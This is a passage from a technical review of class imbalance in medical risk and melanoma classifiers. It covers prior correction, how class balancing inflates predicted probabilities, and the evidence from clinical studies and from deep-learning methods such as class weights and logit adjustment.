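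Wang and colleagues do not name the three training hospitals. They state that the class mix in training was similar to that of the original test set, but the site counts raise some doubt about this. Without the test site and the 40.4% site, melanoma prevalence in the archive is only about 3%. If training prevalence was near that figure, prevalence was already much higher in the original test set than in training. In the two-Gaussian example, lowering the training prevalence of the natural-frequency model from 14.2% to 3% moves the crossing from 30% to about 20%. The position of the crossing therefore depends partly on which hospitals supplied the training data.

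Wang and colleagues also did not correct the imbalanced model for the change in prevalence. Lowering its decision threshold might have removed much of its disadvantage at high prevalence. With an NW head, developers can also change the mix of classes in the support set after training, which they suggest as future work for cases where the new prevalence is known. In the example with three melanomas and 13 benign lesions, switching to eight of each raises the predicted probability of melanoma from 39% to 73% without retraining.

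Wang and colleagues describe four main ways to choose a support set at test time, all of which give the two classes equal weight, but they do not specify which support set the imbalanced model used here. The result suggests that the model kept an imbalanced vote. A network trained with few melanomas in its support set and then tested with equal numbers of both classes would be expected to call too many lesions melanoma, but the experiment showed the opposite. If the vote was imbalanced, some of the difference between the curves came from the votes at test time and could be removed by changing the support set.

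### What the test set leaves out

The test counts exactly match those in HAM10000, which has 6,705 nevi and 1,113 melanomas (7,818 in total), according to Tschandl and colleagues. The dataset's other 2,197 images seem to be missing from the experiment. They include 1,099 benign keratoses, 115 dermatofibromas and 142 vascular lesions, all of which a melanoma classifier should classify as benign.

The models' specificity was therefore probably measured on nevi alone. Tschandl and colleagues note that one kind of benign keratosis can look like melanoma, so doctors often biopsy or remove it. They also partly attribute earlier classifiers' disappointing clinical performance to training data that lacked the variety of real cases. Adding the missing benign lesions could change the two models' specificity by different amounts, which would move the crossing.

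The "Vienna" label is also misleading if the images are from HAM10000, because a skin cancer practice in Queensland supplied 342 of that dataset's melanomas (31%) and 803 of its nevi (12%). Measured sensitivity would then combine results from a European referral centre and an Australian primary-care practice.

Both models were also tested on images from a new hospital, in Vienna, where cameras and patients differed from those in training. The change of hospital affects the comparison between the models less than their absolute accuracies, which reflect both that change and prevalence. Removing benign images does not recreate the full shift from the training hospitals to Vienna.

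### F1 scores at the original prevalence

In the main text, Wang and colleagues report F1 scores on the same Vienna test set with no images removed. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five training runs, on a scale from 0 to 100. The NW results use the whole balanced training set as support.

| Training method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.2 ± 2.9 |
| Ordinary training, classes balanced within each hospital | 63.0 ± 2.5 |
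| NW head, balanced support set | 61.9 ± 3.5 |
| NW head, balanced support set from one hospital at a time | 69.6 ± 2.3 |

Balancing raised the F1 of ordinary training by 4.8 points. This is only moderate evidence of a real gain, because there were five runs and the standard deviations were nearly 3 points. The balanced NW head scored about the same as balanced ordinary training, so the benefit does not seem to depend on the NW head. Restricting each support set to one hospital added another 7.7 points. This keeps the model from using differences between hospitals as clues to the diagnosis.

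Balanced training can give a higher F1 even though the imbalanced NW model is more accurate at the same prevalence, because F1 does not count benign lesions that are classified correctly. On this test set, an F1 of 61.9 would correspond to an accuracy of 91% if sensitivity were 50%, or 84% if sensitivity were 90%. Calling every lesion benign would be 85.8% accurate, so a balanced model with this F1 would be less accurate than that if its sensitivity were above about 81%.

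### Later studies on skin images

No later study appears to have trained balanced and imbalanced models on skin images and compared them as test prevalence varied. Godau and colleagues used 30 tasks, none with skin images, and did not compare balanced with natural-frequency training. *MONICA* (2024) compares more than 30 methods for imbalanced data on 12 medical datasets, but each of its skin datasets has one fixed test set, so the results do not show how the methods' rankings change with prevalence.

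The nearest line of research is test-agnostic long-tailed recognition, in which a model learns from data with common and rare classes and is then tested on sets with various class mixes. *Self-Supervised Aggregation of Diverse Experts for Test-Agnostic Long-Tailed Recognition* (2021) defines this problem and introduces a method called SADE. SADE trains three networks, called experts: one for the training mix, one for equally common classes, and one for the reverse of the training mix. At test time, it makes two altered copies of each unlabelled image and weights the experts so that their combined predictions for the two copies agree as closely as possible.

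In *Simultaneous Long-tailed Recognition and Multi-modal Fusion for Highly Imbalanced Multi-modal Data*, Yoon and Kim (2026) extended SADE to combine images with other information. They varied the test mix only for pictures of digits. For this test, they trained the system on data in which the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest. The training-mix expert received a weight of 0.59 when the test set was skewed in the same direction as the training data, and the reverse-mix expert received 0.80 when the skew was reversed.

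The benefit to accuracy was less consistent. Between the two most extreme test mixes, accuracy fell by 2.3 points for their system and 4.1 points for a comparison model with no correction for imbalance. When the training imbalance was 50 to 1, their system's accuracy fell by 2.0 points and the comparison model's by 1.7.

For melanoma, Yoon and Kim used ISIC 2020 images with each patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. They kept prevalence at about 1.7% in both training and testing and learned the experts' weights from labelled training data. The training-mix expert received a weight of 0.66, the equal-class expert 0.21 and the reverse-mix expert 0.13. These weights are plausible when no shift is expected, but the experiment does not test what happens when prevalence changes.

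Their system had the highest F1 of the six they compared, 0.60. Its accuracy was 98.06%, slightly below the 98.26% that calling every lesion benign would have given. The F1 scores are probably averages over the melanoma and benign classes, because SADE's reported F1 of 0.54 and accuracy of 95.3% are incompatible if F1 refers to melanoma alone. If they are averages, calling every lesion benign would score about 0.50, and the scores cannot be compared with those of Wang and colleagues.

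Nguyen and colleagues trained models on data from seven sites and tested them at two other real sites, where melanoma prevalence was 20.8% (New York) and 7.1% (Sydney). Their method, CoPA, adjusts predictions to the melanoma prevalence expected at each site given the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. It achieved a higher F1 than ordinary training at both sites. They did not compare it with class-balanced ordinary training, and the sites differed in more than prevalence.

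## What balancing does to predicted probabilities

Nguyen and colleagues' method adjusts each prediction for the melanoma prevalence expected at a site. If only prevalence differs between training and use, the adjustment is a short calculation with Bayes' rule. The same calculation shows how label-balanced training distorts a model's probabilities.

### Converting a score from one prevalence to another

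The odds of melanoma are the probability of melanoma divided by the probability of a benign lesion. Writing Bayes' rule for each diagnosis and dividing one by the other gives

P(y = 1 | x) / P(y = 0 | x) = [π/(1 − π)] · [P(x | y = 1) / P(x | y = 0)].

The first factor is the prior odds, which depend only on prevalence. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the lesion's appearance is among melanomas as among benign lesions. Label shift changes the prior odds but not the likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. With logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)], also known as the log-odds, a probability pₛ that is correct at the training prevalence πₛ becomes

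logit(pₜ) = logit(pₛ) + logit(πₜ) − logit(πₛ)

at the deployment prevalence πₜ. This is prior correction. It moves every score by the same amount on the log-odds scale, whatever the image shows. In terms of probabilities,

pₜ = r pₛ / [r pₛ + q (1 − pₛ)], where r = πₜ/πₛ and q = (1 − πₜ)/(1 − πₛ).

Elkan (2001) proves an equivalent formula in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. The theorem applies to true probabilities, so a corrected score is right only if the original score was right for the training prevalence.

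King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, recommend the correction to political scientists who study wars. In their data on pairs of countries, only 1,042 of 303,814 observations (0.34%) were at war. Researchers could save most of the cost of data collection by recording every war and only a small random sample of the peaceful pairs. Logistic regression models the log-odds as a constant, the intercept, plus a weighted sum of the predictors. If that form is correct, the lopsided sample distorts only the intercept, and King and Zeng repair it by subtracting

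ln[((1 − τ)/τ) · (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))],

where τ is the share of wars in the population and ȳ their share in the sample. This is the same shift as above with its sign reversed. For equal numbers of wars and peaceful pairs, it is 5.67. Epidemiologists and econometricians had been using the method since the 1970s.

Balancing a melanoma archive is the same kind of sampling. For an ideal model trained on a balanced version of ISIC 2020 and used at the original prevalence, the training log-odds are logit(0.5) = 0 and the deployment log-odds are logit(0.0176) = −4.02, so every score must fall by 4.02:

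| Balanced model's score | Log-odds | Corrected log-odds | Risk at 1.76% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −2.20 | −6.22 | 0.2% |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | −4.02 | 1.76% |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | −1.82 | 13.9% |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | −1.08 | 25.4% |

A doctor who reads a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of melanoma overestimates the risk more than sixfold. Melanoma is the more likely diagnosis only when the score exceeds 0.982. If the scores followed the two-Gaussian example, the balanced model's predictions would average 23%, although only 1.76% of the lesions are melanomas.

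A balanced model is trained at 50% prevalence, where the prior odds are 1, so the odds in its uncorrected score equal the likelihood ratio. A score of 0.9 means that the lesion's appearance is nine times as common among melanomas as among benign lesions. Elkan considers a 50% training prevalence reasonable when developers do not yet know the deployment prevalence, since they can convert the scores once they have an estimate. But they can convert scores from a model trained at the natural frequency just as easily.

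### Balancing as a moved threshold

Prior correction preserves the order of the scores, so an ideal balanced model and an ideal natural-frequency model have the same AUROC. A lesion scores above 50% in the balanced model exactly when its probability in the natural-frequency model exceeds the prevalence in the original training data. Balancing ISIC 2020 and keeping the default 50% threshold therefore gives the same classifications as training on the original data and lowering the threshold to 1.76%. In the two-Gaussian example, lowering the natural-frequency model's threshold from 50% to 14.2% gives it the same accuracy line as the balanced model.

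Elkan gives the general rule. To make a learning method that uses the threshold p₀ behave as though it used p*, a developer multiplies the number of negative training examples by

[p*/(1 − p*)] · [(1 − p₀)/p₀].

For the default p₀ of 0.5, this factor is p*/(1 − p*). Full balancing multiplies the number of negatives by π/(1 − π), so it corresponds to a threshold of p* = π. Any method of changing the number of negatives works, as long as the mix of cases within the negative class stays the same.

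The threshold also implies a judgement about costs. If correct calls cost nothing, expected cost is lowest when the threshold is

p* = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed melanoma).

A threshold of 1.76% suits a clinic that considers one missed melanoma as bad as 56 false alarms. Balancing malignant against benign lesions in SLICE-3D instead implies a ratio of about 1,020 false alarms to one missed cancer. The harm of missing a cancer does not vary in this way between archives, but full balancing makes a clinic's tolerance for false alarms depend on how the data were collected. Elkan advises training on the data as they are and setting the threshold from the harm of each kind of error.

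Real learning methods only approximate the ideal. Elkan finds little reason to rebalance for a Bayesian classifier, which models each class separately, because changing the class mix changes only the estimated prior. The mix also has little effect on which questions a decision tree uses to split the data, but it has much more effect on pruning, which removes branches to avoid overfitting. If one class is rare, the C4.5 algorithm often prunes the tree down to a single node that assigns every case to the common class. Elkan treats this as a reason to prune less.

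The equivalence can also fail when a model is too simple for its task, because the model's best fit then depends on which cases dominate the training data. King and Zeng note that prior correction is slightly less reliable in this situation than weighting the sampled cases to match their population shares.

They also identify a real problem with rare events: logistic regression tends to underestimate their probability in finite samples. For a simplified model with one predictor, they approximate the error in the intercept as

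(π − 0.5) / [nπ(1 − π)].

With 25 events among 2,500 cases, this is −0.02. Balancing the classes without correcting the probabilities would introduce an error of +4.6.

### Ovarian tumours and simulated patients

The main test of these predictions in medicine is *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022). Its case study covers 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for a tumour in or near an ovary, 658 of whom had a malignancy. The researchers predicted malignancy from the woman's age, the tumour's size and its number of papillary structures (small projections inside the tumour). They fitted ordinary logistic regression and a penalised version, which limits overfitting, to the original data and to data balanced by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE. They then tested all eight models on 674 women with the original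 class mix.

AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.80 for every model. The calibration intercept is the constant that must be added to the predicted log-odds to make them right on average. A negative value means the model overestimates risk. The intercepts were 0.05 and 0.06 without balancing, and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it. The training set had 518 malignancies among 2,695 women, so prior correction predicts a shift of ln(518/2,177), or −1.44.

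At the default threshold, the models trained on the original data caught only about 30% of the malignancies, with a specificity of 96%. Results like this lead developers to balance their data, but lowering the threshold to 19.2%, the training prevalence, had much the same effect. Both approaches gave sensitivities between 69% and 75% and specificities between 74% and 78%.

The inflated probabilities matter when doctors choose their own threshold. A doctor who refers women for specialist surgery at a 30% risk accepts up to seven unnecessary referrals for every three necessary ones. By the formula, a balanced model here would give a score of 30% to a woman whose risk is about 9%. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured the consequences with net benefit:

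net benefit = [true positives − false positives · t/(1 − t)] / number of patients,

where t is the doctor's threshold. At thresholds of 30% and above, the balanced models had negative net benefit, which makes them worse than referring nobody.

The researchers then simulated 24 scenarios, varying the size of the training set (2,500 or 5,000), the number of predictors (3 to 24) and the share of patients with the event. They ran each scenario 2,000 times and tested the models on 100,000 simulated patients. The median calibration intercepts were close to the predicted shifts:

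| Share with the event | Predicted shift, ln[π/(1 − π)] | Median intercept after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

Without balancing, the medians were between −0.05 and 0.03. Balancing never raised the median AUROC, and undersampling often lowered it, especially when events were rare and there were many predictors. At a 1% event rate, the models trained without balancing had a median sensitivity of zero at the default threshold, but here too, moving the threshold gave results similar to balancing.

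### Models other than logistic regression

Logistic regression suits the theory because its explicit intercept can absorb the shift. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to tree-based models, using simulations and data from the International Stroke Trial. Models trained on balanced data were again poorly calibrated. Converting their predictions with a formula generally improved calibration and left AUROC the same.

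Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, compared six learning algorithms, each trained on the original data and on four balanced versions of it. They also found that balanced models overestimated risk. Two of the algorithms undersample by design. Even without additional balancing, their median intercepts were about −1.3 at a 20% event rate, close to the predicted shift of −1.39.

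Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, were a partial exception. Those trained on oversampled data often stayed well calibrated in the simulations, but they overestimated risk in a case study of deaths among intensive-care patients.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, provide the broadest evidence from real patients: ten clinical datasets with 605,842 people. They invited the developers of several published models to retrain them on balanced data, changing nothing else. Four of their results show how far the calibration intercept follows the formula:

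| Outcome and model | Prevalence | Predicted shift | Original data | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
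| Death within 48 hours, boosted trees | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

Undersampling produced nearly the predicted shift in all four. Oversampling and SMOTE did so in logistic regression but sometimes had a much smaller effect in tree-based models. This is probably because a tree can keep dividing the data until each final group contains a single class. Copying a positive case 20 times then leaves its group entirely positive. Deleting negatives changes the groups because it removes cases that would have separated the positives. This would also explain why Carriero and colleagues' random forests were well calibrated.

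Andersen and colleagues' averages probably understate how much balancing distorts predicted probabilities, because the original training procedure for one of their models may already have balanced the classes. That model, which predicted cardiovascular death among people with prediabetes, had an intercept of −3.30 before any resampling, and only about 3% of patients died.

Class weights can cause the same distortion without altering any patient's data. Miguel-Medina, Góngora Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, predicted death after heart surgery in 325 patients, of whom 8% died. They avoided SMOTE because it could create unrealistic patients, but gave each death 11.5 times the weight of a survival. In an ideal model, those weights would turn an 8% risk into a score of 50%. They tuned the decision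 threshold, which corrects the classifications but leaves the scores unchanged. Their web application is also meant to show doctors the predicted probability.

How developers test their models can also hide the problem. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) estimates, from a random sample of 300 applications of SMOTE, that 37% resample the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets. The test set then contains synthetic cases derived from training patients, which inflates the test results. If the resampling equalised the classes, the test prevalence is also 50%, so a model that would greatly overstate risk in a clinic can look well calibrated.

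### Balancing followed by recalibration

Developers can argue that balancing does no harm if they then recalibrate the model by adjusting its scores to match observed frequencies. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested a simple version, in which they added one constant to the balanced model's log-odds and fitted that constant on the original training data. This brought the median intercepts to between −0.07 and 0.03, close to those of models trained without balancing. If balancing has changed only the class proportions, developers can instead calculate the constant from the prior-correction formula.

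A new constant does not change the calibration slope, which measures whether predictions are too extreme. If the slope is 0.5 and the intercept is right, a prediction of 90% should have been 75%. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations, SMOTE and, to a lesser extent, oversampling gave slopes below 1. Carriero and colleagues also adjusted only the intercept, which left the slopes unchanged. Adjusting the slope too might therefore have corrected some of the miscalibration that they describe as uncorrectable. However, they fitted the new constant on their test data, which makes recalibration look better than it would in practice.

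SMOTE is harder to correct for because it creates synthetic positive cases, which changes the features of the positive class as well as its size. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) applied prior correction to boosted trees trained with SMOTE on five datasets and measured expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies across groups of similar predictions. Prior correction left the error essentially unchanged, at 0.096 compared with 0.090 without it. Recalibration on held-out data reduced the error to 0.026.

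Liu attributes the failure to SMOTE changing what positive cases look like. The trees' predicted probabilities may also have moved only slightly toward the new prevalence, as in Andersen and colleagues' intensive-care model, so that the full correction overshot. In either case, the formula is unsafe after SMOTE unless someone checks the corrected probabilities on real cases.

Balancing followed by recalibration is close to harmless if the model still has enough data to learn from. Undersampling ISIC 2020 to equal classes would keep only 584 of its 32,542 benign images. In the simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, undersampling sometimes left about 25 patients with the event and 25 without it to fit a model with 24 predictors. Ordinary logistic regression then failed to converge, and resetting the intercept could not fix that.

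Recalibration data must also match the prevalence in the clinic where doctors will use the model. A model recalibrated to the 1.76% prevalence of ISIC 2020 would greatly underestimate the risk of a typical lesion in a clinic where 10% of lesions are melanomas. The correction would be to add a further 1.82 to its log-odds.

Recalibration can lower AUROC when it requires setting aside training data. In Liu's experiments, SMOTE raised the average AUROC from 0.850 to 0.867, but the average fell to 0.848 when Liu set aside 30% of the training data for recalibration. The recalibrated SMOTE models were better calibrated than models trained on the original data, but Liu did not recalibrate the latter, so the improvement is not evidence in favour of SMOTE.

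Van den Goorbergh and colleagues conclude that balancing and then recalibrating is worth the effort only if balancing improves the ranking of patients. Balancing has seldom done so in clinical data. Andersen and colleagues found typical changes in AUROC of −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE. The clearest gain was in a random forest that predicted low blood sugar from 3.7 million intensive-care measurements, where undersampling raised AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91 but lowered the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.22 to 0.19. Carriero and colleagues found that balancing improved how random forests and support vector machines ranked patients when only 2% of patients had the event.

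All these models used measurements that people had chosen in advance, such as age, blood tests and tumour size. A neural network that classifies skin lesions must learn its own features from the pixels, and balancing can change which features it learns.

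## When balancing changes what a neural network learns

With unlimited data and an ideal model, balancing the classes has the same effect as moving the threshold. A real neural network learns from a limited number of images and can fit nearly all of them. Balancing can then change how the network ranks lesions, which moving the threshold cannot do. Balancing can also shift the scores by less than the theory predicts.

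### Discarded benign lesions and repeated melanomas

Unlike moving the decision threshold, undersampling discards training images, which makes the data less varied. Reducing HAM10000 to equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions would keep only 1,113 of the 8,902 images of other lesions. Dermatofibromas, a rare benign type, would fall from 115 images to about 14.

Oversampling keeps every benign image, but in ISIC 2020 each melanoma would appear about 56 times in every pass through the data. The network might then memorise incidental details of those photographs, such as a hair or a shadow. Flipping or cropping the copies makes them vary but adds no new melanomas.

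The evidence for memorisation is mixed. Öztürk and Çukur found that adding altered copies of the training images lowered one network's AUROC on validation images from 0.933 to 0.900, and they suggest that repeated melanomas caused the drop. On separate test images, the AUROC fell only from 0.881 to 0.872.

In *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks*, Buda, Maki and Mazurowski (2017) looked for memorisation on a much larger scale. They removed images from three collections of digits and everyday photographs to create imbalances of up to 5,000 to 1, and trained over 23,000 networks. Oversampling did not widen the gap between training and test accuracy.

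In most of their tests on the two simpler collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10, oversampling also raised AUROC, computed for each class against the rest and then averaged. Undersampling often did worse than leaving the data alone. AUROC measures ranking, so changing the threshold would not reproduce these differences. One likely reason oversampling helps is that networks learn from small batches, which can miss a rare class entirely. In ISIC 2020, 77% of random batches of 15 contain no melanoma.

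The benefit did not extend to ImageNet. When 900 of its 1,000 classes were cut to a hundredth of the size of the others, average AUROC was 0.904 without resampling and 0.883 with oversampling. Buda and colleagues caution that differences this small could be noise, although the three runs of each method gave similar results. For CIFAR-10, they kept the run that scored best on the test set out of eight, which favours methods whose results vary more from run to run.

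They also tested thresholding, which divides the network's output for each class, yᵢ(x), by that class's share of the original data, πᵢ:

corrected score for class i ∝ yᵢ(x)/πᵢ.

With two classes, thresholding is prior correction to 50% prevalence. In experiments by Buda and colleagues, it improved accuracy on test sets where the classes were equally common, and it worked particularly well after oversampling. This is surprising because an ideal network trained on oversampled data would already give scores suited to equally common classes, so correcting them again should overshoot. The improvement suggests that oversampling had moved the networks' scores only part of the way. Buda and colleagues advise against thresholding after undersampling.

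### Class weights that lose their effect

Class weights can fail to shift a network once it fits every training image, because they then multiply losses that are all close to zero. For example, if the network gives a training melanoma a probability of 0.999, the cross-entropy loss for that image is 0.001. A weight of 56 raises this to 0.056, which is still too small to change the network much.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks on 5,000 photographs each of cats and dogs for 1,000 passes. They used class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256 and trained each configuration from nine random initialisations. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. By the end, the weights had no clear relationship to that number, and every unregularised network had an accuracy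 between 80% and 85%.

The result held when 5% of the training images had the wrong label. It also held for a language model that judged whether two sentences had the same meaning, although the effect took over 100 training passes to settle, and developers usually train that model for three or four.

In a further test, Byrd and Lipton removed many images of one animal and used weights to compensate. The networks still favoured the more common animal, so the weights did not reverse the effect of removing images. This may explain why thresholding worked better on Buda and colleagues' oversampled networks than on their undersampled ones.

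The theory behind the experiment concerns linear classifiers on data that a straight boundary can separate perfectly. With long training, the boundary approaches the one with the widest gap between the classes. Its position depends on where the nearest examples lie, not on how heavily each is weighted. Duplicating examples should therefore have no more lasting effect than weighting them, whereas deleting examples can move the boundary. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formally analyzes how weights affect both the course of training and performance on new data.

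In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, class weights kept part of their effect when the network was trained with an L2 penalty, which discourages large network weights, or with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not preserve the effect. The influence of a class weight therefore depends on settings that developers choose for other reasons.

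Class weights probably affect most melanoma classifiers, because many of these networks use batch normalisation and training is often short. Öztürk and Çukur trained their networks for 15 passes through the data, and Wang and colleagues trained theirs for five. But a developer who sets weights of 56 to 1 cannot assume that the log-odds have moved by the full 4.02 that prior correction would subtract.

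### Natural features with a balanced classifier

Balancing only the last layer avoids teaching the feature extractor from repeated or discarded images. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, compared this with balancing the whole network. They drew training images from class j with probability

pⱼ = nⱼ^q / Σᵢ nᵢ^q,

where nⱼ is the number of images in the class. Setting q to 1 keeps the natural frequencies, and setting it to 0 makes the classes equal. A value of ½ is a compromise that would raise melanoma's share of ISIC 2020 from 1.76% to 11.8%.

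In classifier retraining, the network first learns at natural frequencies. Developers then freeze its features, reset the last layer and train that layer with equal classes. Kang and colleagues tested this on a version of ImageNet with between 5 and 1,280 training images per class, and measured accuracy on equal numbers of each class:

| Training | All classes | Over 100 images | Under 20 images |
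|---|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies throughout | 44.4% | 65.9% | 7.7% |
| Equal classes throughout | 45.1% | 61.8% | 15.5% |
| Gradual change from natural to equal | 47.2% | 61.9% | 19.4% |
| Natural, then whole network retrained | 46.3% | 55.4% | 24.5% |
| Natural, then last layer retrained | 49.5% | 61.5% | 27.0% |

Training on the natural class frequencies produced the best features, even for recognising rare classes. Balancing the classes from the start for the whole network raised overall accuracy by less than one point, while retraining only the last layer with balanced classes raised it by five. But accuracy on the common classes fell by more than four points, and this loss would count for more in the overall accuracy if the test set had kept the natural frequencies.

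The procedure here targets equal prevalence, which is 50% for a two-class melanoma model. It could target another prevalence by using batches with that share of melanomas. Retraining the last layer is more flexible than moving a threshold because it can change how much each feature counts, and therefore how the model ranks cases.

A quicker version skips retraining and divides each class's last-layer weights by a power of their overall size. It relies on common classes having larger weights. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (*Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, 2020) found this pattern when they trained with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, but not with Adam, another standard training algorithm. Öztürk and Çukur trained their skin-lesion networks with Adam.

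A classifier may still favor common classes after retraining. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimates this bias from the model's average predicted probability for each class and corrects for it. For a classifier retrained with Kang and colleagues' method, the correction raised accuracy by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.3 points on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs.

### Putting the class frequencies into the loss

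Menon and colleagues' method, logit adjustment, can change either the finished scores or the training loss. Let f(x) be the network's score for melanoma on the log-odds scale, and π the training prevalence. The version for finished scores trains the network normally, then calls a lesion melanoma if

f(x) − τ logit(π) > 0.

With the tuning constant τ set to 1, this is prior correction to 50% prevalence. The other version adds the offset during training, so that the loss for a lesion with label y is

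L = −y log σ(f(x) + τ logit(π)) − (1 − y) log[1 − σ(f(x) + τ logit(π))],

where σ converts log-odds into a probability. *BeeTLe* (2023), which applies the method to predicting which protein fragments antibodies recognise, gives this two-class form. Developers drop the offset when they use the network.

In ISIC 2020, the offset is −4.02. For a lesion whose risk in that archive is 1.76%, the network must learn f(x) = 0, which becomes a score of 0.5 once the offset is gone. Logit adjustment therefore targets 50% prevalence without repeating or discarding any images. *Learning Imbalanced Data with Vision Transformers* (2022) extends the offset to any known deployment prevalence πₜ:

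offset = logit(πₛ) − logit(πₜ).

For a clinic where 10% of lesions are melanomas, the offset would be −1.82 instead of −4.02.

A class weight multiplies the loss, so it has little effect once the loss is near zero. With the offset, the network must raise a melanoma's score by a further 4.02 to reach the same loss. Menon and colleagues argue that this makes logit adjustment more suitable for networks that fit their training data. But the advantage may shrink in very long training runs, because the offset stays fixed while the scores can keep growing.

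Menon and colleagues also compared ordinary training with both versions of their method at τ = 1. The table gives the average error rate over classes:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Finished scores adjusted | Loss adjusted | Share of the gain from adjusting finished scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, imbalanced | 27.2% | 22.6% | 22.3% | 94% |
| CIFAR-100, imbalanced | 61.6% | 58.2% | 56.1% | 61% |
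| ImageNet, imbalanced | 53.1% | 49.7% | 48.9% | 82% |
| iNaturalist | 38.7% | 34.0% | 33.6% | 93% |

Adjusting a trained network's scores does not change the network itself, so most of the improvement came from the equivalent of moving the threshold. Changing the training added between 0.3 and 2.1 points.

The constant τ allows for networks whose probabilities are poorly calibrated. When Menon and colleagues adjusted the scores after training, the best value of τ reduced the CIFAR-10 error from 22.6% to 19.1%. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) shows that the loss version does not guarantee the lowest average error over classes, even with unlimited data, unless τ is 1.

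Combining logit adjustment with balanced sampling can correct for the same imbalance twice. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested the combination on CIFAR-100. Accuracy was 45.8% with balanced sampling, 47.2% with logit adjustment and 45.0% with both. Compared with logit adjustment alone, the combination raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 26.1% to 31.4% but lowered it on the most common ones from 62.4% to 48.7%. A second correction had helped Buda and colleagues' oversampled networks, so developers need to check how much of the first correction a network has learned.

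No version of the offset makes up for having few melanomas to learn from. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that logit adjustment assumes each class looks the same in training and testing. A network may give the few training images of a rare class similar features but give new images of that class widely scattered ones, and correcting the prevalence does not reduce that scatter.

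### A loss for a known prevalence

*Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) presents a loss for medical datasets whose class mix reflects how the data were collected rather than how common each class is. In its example, a network trained on 357 malignant and 322 benign lung nodules misclassified about a quarter of each class. If one nodule in a hundred were malignant, using this network would mean recalling almost a quarter of patients for further examination.

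For an image x with diagnosis y and a network with parameters w, their loss is

L = log p(y | w) − log p(y | x, w).

The second term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The first contains the network's average probability for that diagnosis across the intended population. To estimate this average from a training batch, Le Folgoc and colleagues weight each image by the true prevalence of its class divided by the class's share of the batch. They assume that developers know the true prevalence, which the method targets.

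The loss rewards a network for giving a melanoma a higher probability than it gives to lesions on average. A network that assigns a melanoma 20% when its average is 2% has a loss of log(0.02/0.20), or −2.3. If both figures doubled, the loss would be the same, so it does little to fix the overall level of the predictions. Le Folgoc and colleagues observed this in a small example with a true prevalence of 1%: their loss captured the association between a trait and a disease but did not recover the prevalence. They therefore propose an optional second term,

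−N Σ π(y) log p(y | w),

where π(y) is the known frequency of each diagnosis and N sets how strongly it counts, as though the developer had already seen N cases. Increasing N moved the predictions towards the specified prevalence.

Some researchers consider it misguided to correct only the decision threshold, because a model trained on the wrong prevalence is likely to learn wrong associations. Correctly specified logistic regression is a counterexample, because King and Zeng showed that changing the training prevalence changes only its intercept. The objection is stronger for models that are too simple for the data or are regularized.

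### Ranking gains on skin images

To tell whether balancing has improved a melanoma classifier's ranking, researchers need AUROC or sensitivity at a fixed specificity. Öztürk and Çukur report AUROC for networks trained with and without class weights:

| Test set | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2020, held-out part of the training data | 0.839 | 0.842 |
| ISIC 2020, official test set | 0.815 | 0.825 |
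| ISIC 2019, melanomas and nevi | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| HAM10000, melanomas and nevi | 0.983 | 0.986 |

All four differences favour the weights, but they are small. The held-out part of ISIC 2020 contains only about 73 melanomas, so each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.03. On the same images, pretraining the network on everyday photographs raised AUROC from 0.798 to 0.839, about 12 times the gain from the weights.

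The weights had a larger effect on accuracy, which fell from 98.1% to 96.4%. Lowering the threshold would also reduce accuracy, because the network would classify more lesions as melanoma. The published results do not show how many more melanomas the weighted network detected, because Öztürk and Çukur averaged sensitivity over both classes in proportion to their size.

The paper's own method produced a larger gain in ranking. It trains the network to place lesions of the same class close together. Each training group has three lesions, two from one class and one from the other, so both classes contribute at every step. AUROC on the official test set was 0.889, compared with 0.825 for the weighted classifier. The loss and the network architecture also differed, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of balancing.

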